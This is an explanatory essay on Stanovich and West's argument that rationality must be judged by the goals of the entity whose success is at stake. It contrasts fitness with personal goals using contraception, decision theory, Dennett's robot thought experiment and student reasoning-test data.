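# The level at which rationality is judged in evolved and trained agents

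## Goals, fitness and choice: the ideas the question rests on

The question of levels in the theory of rationality concerns agents shaped by another process, as humans are by natural selection and AI systems are by training. An observer can judge such an agent's choice by the agent's own goals or by whatever quantity the shaping process tends to raise. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that the standard has to match the entity whose success is at stake, so the same act can be good for a person's genes and a mistake for the person, or the reverse.

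Contraception is the everyday case. Take a couple with two children who could feed, house and bring up a third, and who use contraception because they would rather have the time and the sleep. The choice serves their goals. It also leaves fewer copies of their genes in the next generation than they could have left. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who popularised the view of evolution from the side of the gene, wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that people rebel against their genes "in a small way every time we use contraception". (The detail about being able to bring up a third child matters. Contraception that merely spaces births may leave a couple with more surviving children, and then the two measures agree.)

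### Instrumental rationality

The couple's choice is rational in the instrumental sense if it best serves what they want, given what they believe. In *Rationality*, the economists Blume and Easley (2007) describe their discipline's picture of the mind. Its first commitment is that rationality concerns the efficient pursuit of ends, not whether those ends are sensible. The second is that a person's desires do not depend on which options are available.

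The formal version tells an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

V = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with two bets. In the first, the agent loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. If the agent cares only about money, and each euro counts the same, the bet's expected utility is ½·(−10) + ½·20 = 5. The second bet has the same prizes, but the loss is twice as likely as the win, so its expected utility is ⅔·(−10) + ⅓·20 = 0, and the agent should prefer the first.

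Utility need not be monetary or selfish. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, the expected value of some utility function ranks the gambles exactly as the person does. The preferences must be complete and transitive (someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change how the person ranks the two. A final, technical condition rules out infinitely strong preferences. None of these conditions concerns children, so a couple who prefer sleep to a third child can satisfy them all.

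Blume and Easley distinguish two views of whether a utility function describes anything in a person's head, and economists often switch between them without noticing. On the consistency view, a utility function is only shorthand for a pattern of choices, while on the intentional view, beliefs and desires are real mental states that lead to action. Almost anything that behaves in an orderly way, even a plant, counts as maximising something on the consistency view, so talk of a person's *own* goals, as opposed to the "goals" of the person's genes, relies on the intentional view.

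### What natural selection raises

Natural selection does not require goals. It requires that individuals differ in a trait, that offspring inherit the trait, and that the trait affects reproduction. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, lists these as the conditions under which adaptive traits can evolve. Without inheritance, the process stops. If some deer run faster than others only because they grew up on better pasture, the fast ones will still be more likely to escape predators, but their fawns will be no faster than earlier fawns.

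*In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981), a reply to the philosopher Mary Midgley, explains how genes for maternal care spread. Genes that make mothers care for their young tend to end up in living infants, because the infants who inherit them are the ones who received the care, while genes that make mothers neglect their young usually end up in dead infants. After enough generations, the population is full of genes for maternal care. Nobody intended this, and the explanation doesn't require a gene to have a purpose or a mother to think about her descendants.

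Fitness is the name for the quantity in play: an organism's expected reproductive success, which Dawkins glosses as its success in getting copies of its genes into future generations. The word "expected" does the same work as in expected utility. A strong animal that lightning kills young had high fitness and bad luck. (Biologists often use a wider notion, inclusive fitness, which also takes in an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.)

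Two more terms distinguish what persists through this process from what does not. A *replicator* is the thing that gets copied, usually a gene. A *vehicle* is the thing that replicators build and travel in, usually an organism. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had objected that selection cannot act on genes directly, since it has only bodies to choose among. Dawkins agrees that genes affect their own survival only through bodies, but he answers that bodies reproduce and die, and only genes persist, as copies. He compares bodies to computers programmed to win at chess. The programmer is not there during the game, so the computer has to choose the moves.

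Dawkins also insists that an animal may behave *as if* it had calculated without calculating anything. Someone who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Large fish let small "cleaner" fish pick parasites off them, even inside their mouths, and afterwards usually let them swim away uneaten. This benefits the large fish because each cleaner keeps to one spot, and a client that can return to it avoids a search. A biologist can work this out, but the fish need not. Dawkins treats moral vocabulary similarly. He defines "altruistic" purely by effects on chances of survival, so an oak that grew fewer leaves than suited it, and so cast less shade on the saplings around it, would count as altruistic. Readers who miss the definition will misunderstand the claim about the oak. They are even more likely to miss that "rational" has a technical use of this kind too.

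### Three senses of "rational"

The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik sorted the uses of the word into three, and Bhui and colleagues restate them.

- **PP-rationality** (for psychology and philosophy) looks at the reasoning behind a decision and whether it was appropriate.
- **E-rationality** (for economics) looks at whether choices are consistent with one another, in the sense of the conditions above. How the agent arrived at them is irrelevant.
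- **B-rationality** (for biology) looks at whether the behaviour maximises fitness.

Instrumental rationality draws on the first two. It uses the economist's mathematics, but the phrase "one's own goals, given one's beliefs" reintroduces the mental states that interest psychologists and philosophers. It has no essential connection with the third.

The couple's case shows that the three tests can give different results. If they have weighed the matter sensibly and their preferences are stable and transitive, they pass PP and E. They fail B because they had the means to raise a third child.

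Conversely, an animal can violate E-rationality in ways that raise its fitness. Imagine a bird with three feeding sites, where A yields the most food, B less and C least. The bird usually picks A over B and B over C, but occasionally it flies to C although A is available. If those choices show its preferences, the preferences are circular, which E-rationality forbids. But the sites can change, and a bird that never checked C would keep feeding at A long after C had become the better site. Occasional visits to C can therefore raise the bird's food intake over a season, and so its fitness. Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorenzo Pompilio described real animals that sample in this way. Commenting on that work in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer conclude that the economist's axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

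How badly the bird fails E is debatable. If a visit to C yields both food and information, then "C when the bird has not checked it for a week" is a different option from "C when it checked yesterday", and the bird's choices may no longer form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality similarly criticizes many experiments on people for comparing choices made at different times, since the subjects may simply have changed their minds in between. The couple are a clearer case, because they have no third child however their options are described.

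### The prisoner's dilemma

So far each agent has acted alone, but much of the argument about levels concerns agents whose results depend on one another. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. In the version below, the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

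| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Defect** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting therefore earns a player 2 points instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Because defecting is better either way, game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. But two players who both defect get 0 each, whereas two cooperators would get 1 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any game has this structure if a player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

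If the numbers stand for utility, the table describes a choice between acts. They can also stand for offspring above or below some baseline, and the table then describes selection between inherited types, which involves no choice. If pairs form at random in a large population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors average exactly 1 more, and their share grows until everybody gets 0. The claim that selection raises fitness therefore needs care, because selection spreads the type that is fitter than its current rivals, and here average fitness falls as that type spreads.

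### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The argument from dominance assumed that a player can infer nothing about the other player's act from their own. Newcomb's problem removes that assumption. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which the person will choose. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that the person would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor guessed that the person would take both. The person knows all this.

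| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either column. Yet nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. Nozick remarked that almost everybody finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

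Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the expected-utility formula. They agree that an agent must allow for the effects of its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This has the form of a dominance argument, but it fails because studying changes the probability of passing. The disagreement arises when an act is evidence about some state of the world but has no influence on it.

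*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that, once taken, gives the best expectation. Each state S is weighted by its probability conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. In one standard formulation, the states K describe everything relevant that the act cannot influence, and each keeps the same probability whichever act is under consideration:

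U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A and K)

In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks whether people should act only for the sake of what they might bring about, or whether it is enough that an act correlates strongly with something desirable.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and utility is money. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favors one box, as it would with any predictor right more than 50.05% of the time. Under CDT, the probability that the million is in the box is the same for both acts, because the choice can't change what is already there. So whatever that probability is, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more.

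The main argument for one box is that people who take it end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, which does not make them rational. They have a case of their own in which the intuition runs the other way. Suppose a gene causes a disease and also gives its carriers a taste for some harmless pleasure. Indulging is bad news about one's genes, but abstaining will not change them, and it seems foolish to give up the pleasure merely to avoid the news. (Some defenders of EDT answer that anyone who notices the taste already has the bad news, so that indulging adds nothing to it.)

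The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a Newcomb problem when the two players think alike. Let q be the probability that the other player does whatever this one does. Under EDT, cooperating is worth q·1 + (1 − q)·(−1) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth (1 − q)·2 + q·0 = 2 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above ¾. At q = 0.9, for instance, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. Under CDT, this player's choice cannot influence the other's, however similar the two may be. If p is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting 2p, so defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, even against an exact copy.

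## Stanovich and West's argument that the standard must match the entity

Stanovich and West took up the question of levels because of a dispute over why people seem to reason badly. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists ran hundreds of experiments in which people misjudged probabilities, tested hypotheses badly or broke the axioms of utility theory. Some researchers, whom Stanovich calls Meliorists, concluded that human reasoning has systematic faults and that people could learn to do better. Their opponents, the Panglossians, preferred other explanations, such as lapses of attention, tasks that overloaded memory, misleading questions, or researchers who were wrong about the right answer. Evolution seemed to support the Panglossians, because if natural selection favoured the mental habit behind an odd answer, the habit might be sensible.

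Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, accept that many of the habits are adaptations, but they argue that showing a habit is good for genes does not show whether it is good for the person.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Instrumental rationality is about how well a person's choices serve that person's goals, given the person's beliefs. The maximising happens at the level of the person.
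2. Adaptation is about how well a trait promoted the copying of the genes behind it. The optimising happens at the level of the genes.
3. The two can conflict. Some behaviour that leaves more copies of a person's genes defeats the person's goals.
4. So showing that a behaviour is adaptive does not show that the person is rational.

The conclusion needs the conflict in premise 3 to involve somebody who is adaptive without being rational, but the couple who use contraception are rational without being adaptive. Suppose that one evening the same couple have no condoms, give in to desire, and conceive a third child they had firmly decided against having. By their own standards they made a mistake that evening, even if they come to love the child. They also left more copies of their genes than they would have if they had been cautious.

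Stanovich and West deny that "adaptive" implies "rational", but they seem to think that adaptiveness is decent evidence of rationality. They stress that the two standards agree in the vast majority of everyday situations. For example, a person who automatically steers around the furniture is doing what selection favoured and also what she wants. Stanovich and West think the rare conflicts may still matter a lot, because modern societies often require abstract reasoning, for which people's automatic habits are a poor fit.

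### Anderson, Cooper and Skyrms

In 2000, Stanovich and West credited the distinction to the cognitive psychologist John Anderson, who had proposed in 1990 that researchers could predict how the mind works by assuming that evolution had fitted it to its environment. In his method, *rational analysis*, the researcher starts with a guess about the goal of some mental ability and a description of its environment. The researcher then works out which behaviour would best achieve the goal there, assuming as little as possible about the mind's machinery, and checks whether people behave that way.

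One of Anderson's applications concerns judgments of cause and effect. A gardener wants to know whether a fertiliser makes her plants flower. Of ten plants that had it, eight flowered and two did not. Two plants that never had it flowered as well. Is the fertiliser any good? She can't tell until she counts the plants that had no fertiliser and no flowers. If there are eight of those, then 80% flowered with fertiliser and 20% without, and the fertiliser looks excellent. If there are none, then 80% flowered with it and 100% without, and she should stop buying it. Yet people give that last number, the cases where cause and effect are both absent, much less weight than the others. Anderson's model of an optimally adapted mind predicts the neglect. (One plausible rationale is that most causes and most effects are rare, so cases with neither are everywhere and one more of them carries little information.)

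Anderson did not claim that adaptive rationality helps a gardener who has bought a useless fertiliser. He distinguished it from the standards that researchers use for decisions and social judgments, and allowed that people might meet the first and fail the others. He granted that there could be good arguments for maximising money or happiness, though evolution optimises neither. But he described what evolution does optimise as "the species", rather than the gene or the person. Stanovich later listed the idea that genes exist for the sake of the species as a popular misunderstanding of evolution. So Anderson made the distinction that Stanovich and West wanted, but named the wrong entity.

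Stanovich and West also draw on mathematical models by William Cooper (1989) and the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1996), in which selection favours behaviour that the theory of rational choice forbids. Skyrms added that he was not criticising the theory as a guide to choosing. He thought evolutionary theorists and decision theorists ask different questions and may therefore get different answers.

Stanovich and West call the gene-serving standard "evolutionary rationality". They avoid the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's term "adaptive rationality" because "adaptive" can also describe behaviour that suits a person's present goals, which they want to keep distinct from behaviour that serves the genes.

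### Two optimisation procedures

Stanovich and West name two rationalities but then remark that the terms refer to optimisation procedures at the subpersonal and personal levels, and not really to two types of rationality.

An optimisation procedure compares variants by some measure and keeps the ones that do better. In natural selection, the variants are inherited traits, the measure is copies of genes, and the comparison takes generations. In deliberation, the variants are options that a person has thought of, the measure is how much the person values the likely results, and it may all be over in a minute. Neither procedure has to reach the best possible result. (Anderson assumed only that evolution finds local maxima, meaning designs that no small change would improve.)

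Calling a behaviour "evolutionarily rational" means only that selection favoured it, and the word "rational" adds nothing to the biology. A gene has no beliefs and no options, so the couple did not have to choose between being rational as persons are and being rational as genes are. The remark matters because talk of two rationalities suggests such a choice.

Stanovich and West also connected the two procedures with two kinds of mental process. *System 1* is their label for processes that are automatic, mostly unconscious and cheap to run. *System 2* is the slower, controlled kind of reasoning that can override them. Their hypothesis was that the features of System 1 closely track the reproduction of genes, while System 2 is mainly a control system for the interests of the whole person. When the two systems recommend different things, people who let System 2 decide should then do better by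 their own goals. (Whether scores on reasoning tests bear this out is a separate, empirical matter.)

One can accept the four-step argument and reject this hypothesis, since the argument doesn't mention mental systems. Even if System 2 serves the person, calling it the rational system is a mistake, though a natural one. Stanovich and West explained in a 2003 reply to critics that neither system is rational in itself, because both are subpersonal and rationality belongs to the person. A craving is no more irrational than a kidney is, but a person can be irrational for giving in to the craving at the expense of things she cares about more.

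The correction shows that the word "subpersonal" covers things as different as genes and System 1. System 1 is part of what a person uses to choose. It produces hunger, fear and quick guesses, none of which represents a gene or aims at copying one. These responses are linked to genes historically, because minds that produced them left more descendants.

### How a person's goals come apart from fitness

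Selection built the human mind, but people don't simply want to maximise their fitness, partly because they would have no way to act on the wish. Someone deciding what to eat cannot observe how the meal will affect the number of her grandchildren, and for nearly all of human history nobody knew that genes existed. But she can taste whether food is sweet. Where human tastes evolved, sweetness went with ripe fruit and energy, so people who liked sweet food tended to leave more descendants. This liking for sweetness is a *proxy* for fitness, meaning that selection favoured it only because it went together with leaving more descendants.

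A toy model with invented numbers shows how a proxy that works well in one environment can fail in another. Suppose that eating n sweet things a day is worth 10n − n² to a person's health. The first few do a lot of good, and beyond five each extra one does harm. Someone who never finds more than three a day should eat them all, for a value of 30 − 9 = 21. Her neighbour has a more refined appetite and would stop at five. Since they both eat the same food, selection does not favour the neighbour, and if the refinement takes any extra resources to build, selection will tend to remove it. Many generations later, their descendants live beside a shop that stocks twelve sweet things a day. Eating everything in reach is now worth 120 − 144 = −24, while stopping at five would have been worth 25. The appetite for everything in reach is the same as before, but it now leads to different eating from the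 refined one because more than five sweet things are available.

People can also learn to get a proxy without the thing it stood for. Stanovich and West cite the anthropologist Jerome Barkow's observation that people pursue sex, the means evolution gave them, rather than the end of reproductive success. They also use the example of chess. Selection presumably favoured the ability to reason, and people enjoy using it on a game that does nothing for their genes. If someone wants sex and chess, it is rational, other things being equal, for that person to arrange for more of both.

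The sugar case and the contraception case are easy to run together, and they do not support the same claim.

| Behaviour | Copies of genes, ancestral conditions | Copies of genes, today | The person's goals, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating every sweet thing in reach | more | no more, perhaps fewer | worse, if the person wants to stay healthy |
| Acting on desire without contraception, when one wants no more children | more | more | worse |
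| Steering around obstacles | more | more | better |

In the sugar row, the verdict changes between the two gene columns, where the entity is the same but the environment differs. In the row about desire, the verdict changes between the genes and the person, even when the environment is the same. Only the second kind of case shows that the genes and the person have different interests.

In 2007, commenting on the economist Herbert Gintis's proposal to unify the behavioural sciences, Stanovich wrote that conceptions of rationality "must be kept consistent with the entity whose optimization is at issue". Just before this, he contrasted fitness at the genetic level in the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (the conditions under which selection shaped a trait) with utility at the personal level in the modern world. Both the entity and the environment differ in this contrast, so a reader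 can't tell which is responsible for a given conflict between fitness and utility.

One of the examples in the 2000 article has this problem. In experiments where a subject repeatedly guesses which of two things will happen, both rats and people tend to *match* the probabilities. If the left-hand light comes on 70% of the time, they guess "left" on about 70% of trials. This makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas always guessing "left" would make them right 70% of the time. Stanovich and West cite Gerd Gigerenzer's demonstration that matching could nevertheless be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common.

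How could that be? Competition for food is one way. Imagine a hundred animals and two feeding sites, which supply 70 and 30 units of food. If all the animals crowd into the richer site, they get 0.7 units each, and the first one to leave for the poorer site gets 30. The crowd thins out until about seventy animals are at one site and thirty at the other, with about one unit each. In that world, an animal that divides its visits 70:30 is feeding itself as well as it can, so there is no conflict between the genes and the individual. Matching loses only when the animal sits alone in a laboratory with nobody to share the food. This version of the example therefore supports the point about changed environments and leaves premise 3 where it was. (Matching can evolve in other ways, some of which do set the interests of a lineage against those of its members.)

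These points leave Stanovich and West's conclusion intact and, if anything, give them a second argument for it. Calling something an adaptation makes a claim about the past, so even if the interests of genes and persons had never conflicted within any single environment, an adaptation could still lead people astray after the environment changed.

### Leashes and a robot with a sleeping owner

Stanovich and West used the argument to openly criticize a rival school in their 2003 chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals*, claiming in the subtitle that evolutionary psychology "misconceives human rationality". Stanovich then built a book, *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), around the distinction between these goals. In it he deliberately keeps Dawkins's most provocative vocabulary. He concedes that "interactor", the philosopher David Hull's word, is more accurate than "vehicle" because organisms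 are hardly passive, but he uses "vehicle" because he wants readers to find it disturbing to be one.

The central image of *The Robot's Rebellion* is a leash, which Susan Blackmore's review traces to the biologist E. O. Wilson's claim that genes keep culture on one. A bacterium is on a short leash, because its genes may fix almost exactly what it does in given circumstances. That stops working for long-lived animals in complicated surroundings, where no fixed list of responses could cover everything that might happen. They do better on a long leash, with generic goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. As Blackmore retells the comparison, a driver controls her car directly, but signals took too long to reach a Mars explorer for NASA's engineers to control it that way, so they had to give it general goals and let it carry out the mission. Humans have both kinds of control, with a startle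 response on a short leash and a plan to change careers on a very long one.

Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, questioned the 2000 article's claim that System 2 mainly serves the person's rationality rather than the evolutionary kind. Stanovich and West agree that System 2 is also a product of evolution, so they need to explain why selection would produce a system that serves the person rather than the genes. The leash account offers an answer, which is that flexible planning increased reproduction on average. If flexible planners leave an average of 2.2 surviving children and people who act from habit leave 2.0, selection favours the planners, even though some of them make plans that leave them with no children. But this reply makes the difference between the systems a matter of how closely their results track fitness, and leaves little of the idea that one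 system serves the genes and the other serves the person.

Stanovich also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A man wants to see the year 2401, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four centuries, and he can't count on his descendants to look after it. He could install it at a well-supplied site, but it couldn't move if a danger arose there, and somebody might decide to build a motorway through the site. So he puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and find its own fuel. Because he will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It will also meet other robots that carry sleepers and need the same fuel, so it should be able to work out when an alliance is worth joining.

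The better the robot is at all this, the less its builder can predict what it will end up pursuing. It may take on projects that last a century. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission for another cause, and it may then leave the capsule to run out of power. Dennett was interested in whether the robot's states would really mean anything, but he drew the comparison with genes himself, and noted that people's interests as they conceive them may diverge from those of their genes.

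The comparison fails because a sleeper who wakes in the wrong century has lost something he wanted and can complain about it, whereas genes have no wants and can't complain. Stanovich himself defines a replicator's success only as an increase in its share among competitors. People who "rebel" against their genes, for example by using a condom, therefore wrong nobody and break no agreement, so "rebellion" is rather too strong a word.

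### Memes as a second replicator

Genes are not the only things that spread by copying. Dawkins coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a fashion or a belief, that passes from one mind to another. Stanovich gives memes the same treatment as genes. A chain letter that promises bad luck to anyone who fails to send it on may circulate for decades without doing any of its readers the slightest good. The four-step argument then works again with a different entity in premise 2: an idea that is good at spreading need not be good for the people who hold it. (Researchers dispute whether ideas copy themselves faithfully enough to count as replicators. The argument gets by on less, since it only needs the spread of an idea and its benefit to believers to be different quantities.)

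Memes complicate the picture in which System 1 serves genes and System 2 serves persons. Prospect's review of the book, *what drives the human*, notes that for Stanovich irrationality can come from the analytic system as well as the automatic ones. Someone can reason carefully towards a goal she absorbed as a child and never examined. Blackmore recounts Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it. Huck's urge to help is a gut reaction of sympathy, while his guilt comes from the morality of a slave-owning society. Stanovich wants Huck to follow his gut reaction, though elsewhere he wants people to override their appetite for fat and sugar.

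He therefore can't tell people always to trust reflection over impulse, or culture over biology. He advises them to examine their goals, wherever they came from, and the ideas they use to examine them. He admits that they can't do this from a neutral position. They have to rely on some convictions while testing others, and hope that the whole collection gets better.

### What "the optimised entity" can mean

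All these versions depend on a phrase like "the entity whose optimization is at issue", which can mean the thing an optimising process shapes, the process's measure of success, or whatever makes the choices.

| Process | What it shapes | What it counts as success | What makes the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | bodies and minds, by changing which genes are common | copies of genes | the organism |
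| Designing the robot | the robot | the sleeper alive in 2401 | the robot |
| A person's deliberation | the person's plans | the person's goals | the person |

The argument fails if "the optimised entity" means whatever the process shapes, because selection shapes people. A Panglossian could then say that evolution optimised the human mind, that the standard should match the optimised entity, and that people are therefore optimal. This reasoning goes wrong by leaving out what selection optimised the mind *for*.

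Perhaps the phrase means whatever makes the choices. Genes do not make choices, so on that reading it would be meaningless to call a behaviour rational for the genes, and premise 2 would have nothing to contrast with premise 1.

Premises 1 to 3 must therefore be about what counts as success. Copies of genes are one measure and the person's goals are another, and the third child shows that the two can differ. But the conclusion is about whether a person chooses rationally. To reach that conclusion from a difference between measures, Stanovich and West need a premise that they don't number or state separately, which is that whether someone chooses rationally is judged by what counts as success for that person. The definition of instrumental rationality already guarantees this premise.

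Most of the argument is trivial, but an argument against a confusion should rest on premises that nobody wants to dispute. Premise 3 is the part that could have been false. If people wanted nothing except copies of their genes, and knew how to get them, a behaviour that was adaptive today would also be rational, and the distinction between the two would make no practical difference.

Suppose the robot has joined the alliance, the capsule is losing power, and someone asks whether the robot made a mistake. "Match the standard to the optimised entity" doesn't settle the question, because the designer optimised the robot for the sake of the sleeper. If we separate the robot's role from the sleeper's, we can say that the design failed by the sleeper's standard, though the robot may have chosen well by its own. A fuller version of the principle would also mention the environment. We would then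 judge a choice by the chooser's goals in the chooser's circumstances, and a design by what the shaping process counted as success in the conditions where the shaping took place.

### Whose standard to adopt

Even in this fuller form, the principle rules out only measuring a behaviour by one standard and reporting the result as if it had been measured by the other. It doesn't rank the standards, so a biologist can report that a habit raised fitness and an economist can report that it costs people money.

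Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, adopt the opposite standard to Stanovich's. They argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods developed for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge, because these are the wrong goals from an evolutionary perspective. This is consistent with the principle that the standard must match the entity, so long as the subject is the quality of the mind's design. It would violate the principle to conclude that a person choosing a pension is doing well by her own goals because her habits once suited a forager.

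Stanovich openly sides with humans over their genes, and one section of *The Robot's Rebellion* is titled "Choosing Humans over Genes". Blackmore asks why anyone should make that choice. She accepts his account of genes, memes and vehicles, and agrees that there is no inner self or soul for the rebellion to serve. Given that, she argues, a reasonable person might put the whole ecosystem first, on the grounds that human vehicles are the scourge of the planet, or might care most about the long survival of human genes, or about great science and literature.

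Her objection works against the idea that people should put their own survival and happiness first, an idea the four-step argument does not establish. It is weaker against instrumental rationality, because someone who cares more about the ecosystem than about herself has the ecosystem among her goals, and she is rational if she pursues it well. The same goes for a person who wants as many descendants as possible, but she can't derive this goal from biology alone. Selection favoured her ancestors for leaving descendants, which explains why she exists but gives her no reason to want more descendants unless she already cares about having them.

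A person's own goals may still be bad for her. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* raises the case of a drug addict who wants to keep taking drugs. If rationality is only a matter of how well she serves her goals, an efficient addict looks rational. Stanovich answers in the 2007 commentary that people want more than efficiency. They have preferences about their preferences, so a smoker can prefer to prefer not to smoke, and the conflict between that preference and her desire to smoke can push her to change. This answer helps with the reluctant addict, but not with one who is content and whose preferences about her own preferences all favour the drug.

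While the smoker is struggling to reform, her choices may depend on which of her preferences the situation brings to mind, and so become less consistent. Stanovich concludes that, by the axioms of utility theory, humans are often less rational than bees.

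## What differences between people on reasoning tests show

Stanovich and West hypothesized that System 1 closely tracks the reproduction of genes, while System 2 mainly serves the person. They based this on a pattern in their own data. They had given university students standard puzzles on which people reason badly, and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, a test American universities use for admissions. On several puzzles, most students gave an answer that textbooks count as wrong but that some adaptationist model predicts. The students who gave the textbook answer had higher SAT scores on average.

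In Stanovich and West's explanation, System 1 brings the popular answer to mind for everybody, and people who are better at controlled reasoning override it more often. If their hypothesis is right, the two optimisation procedures conflict on these puzzles, and a person's ability affects which one determines the answer. Stanovich and West call this a conjecture. They measured only answers to puzzles and scores on tests.

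### Linda, four cards and a disease

In the best-known puzzle, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Subjects rank eight statements about her by probability. One says that she is a bank teller, and another says that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Stanovich and West gave the problem to 150 students, and 121 of them (80.7%) ranked the second statement higher. Those 121 students scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29.

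Defenders of the majority say the students were answering a different question. If someone tells you a lot about Linda and then offers "bank teller" alongside "bank teller and feminist", you may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Kahneman and Tversky had tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the share of people who committed the fallacy fell from 85% to 57%. So the misreading probably accounts for some of the errors but leaves many unexplained. Stanovich and West add that the ablest students gave the popular answer less often than others did, though one might expect them to give it most often if it came from skill at working out what speakers mean.

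The second puzzle is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct cards are the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 3, or the A alone.

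Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that choosing the A and the 3 makes sense for someone who is gathering evidence rather than doing logic. To find out whether a plant gives people a rash, you would look at people who had touched the plant and people who had the rash. You wouldn't start with the huge number of people without a rash, although one of them might have touched the plant, which would disprove the hypothesis.

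Stanovich and West used three versions of the task. In one, about travel destinations, subjects test whether a statement is true. In the other two, they check whether anyone is breaking a rule of conduct, either that beer drinkers must be over 21 or that a manager must approve any sale above $30. The table gives the results next to those for Linda. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The last column converts it to the chance that a random student from the group with the textbook answer outscores a random student from the other group, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread.

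| Problem | Gave the textbook answer | SAT gap | Effect size | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 29 of 150 | 82 | 0.746 | 70% |
| Cards: destinations | 17 of 214 | 83 | 0.815 | 72% |
| Cards: drinking age | 143 of 215 | 36 | 0.347 | 60% |
| Cards: sales | 127 of 214 | 9 | 0.088 | 52% |

The 9-point gap on the sales problem could easily be due to chance. On the destinations problem, Stanovich and West also compared the 17 successful students with only the 97 who made the choice that Oaksford and Chater's model predicts. The effect size was 0.812.

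The two systems could explain why the gap shrinks. People quickly see that they should look for an underage drinker, and careful logic leads to the same cards, so a student can succeed by either route. On the destinations problem, the quick response is to pick the cards that the rule mentions, and only controlled reasoning leads to the right ones. Ability should therefore matter most where the two systems lead to different answers. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist Deborah Frisch pointed out that if both systems lead to the same answer on the rule-checking problems, nearly everyone should give it. Yet a third of the students failed the drinking problem and two fifths failed the one about sales. Something other than SAT-type ability must separate these students from the rest, and the account doesn't identify it.

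In the third puzzle, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Many people choose A. Described by deaths, the same programmes become a certain 400 deaths or a one-third chance of none, and many people now prefer the gamble. When Stanovich and West gave the same students both descriptions, most chose consistently, and the consistent students had significantly higher ability than those who switched. (On some other problems where only the wording changes, the abler students were just as likely to switch.)

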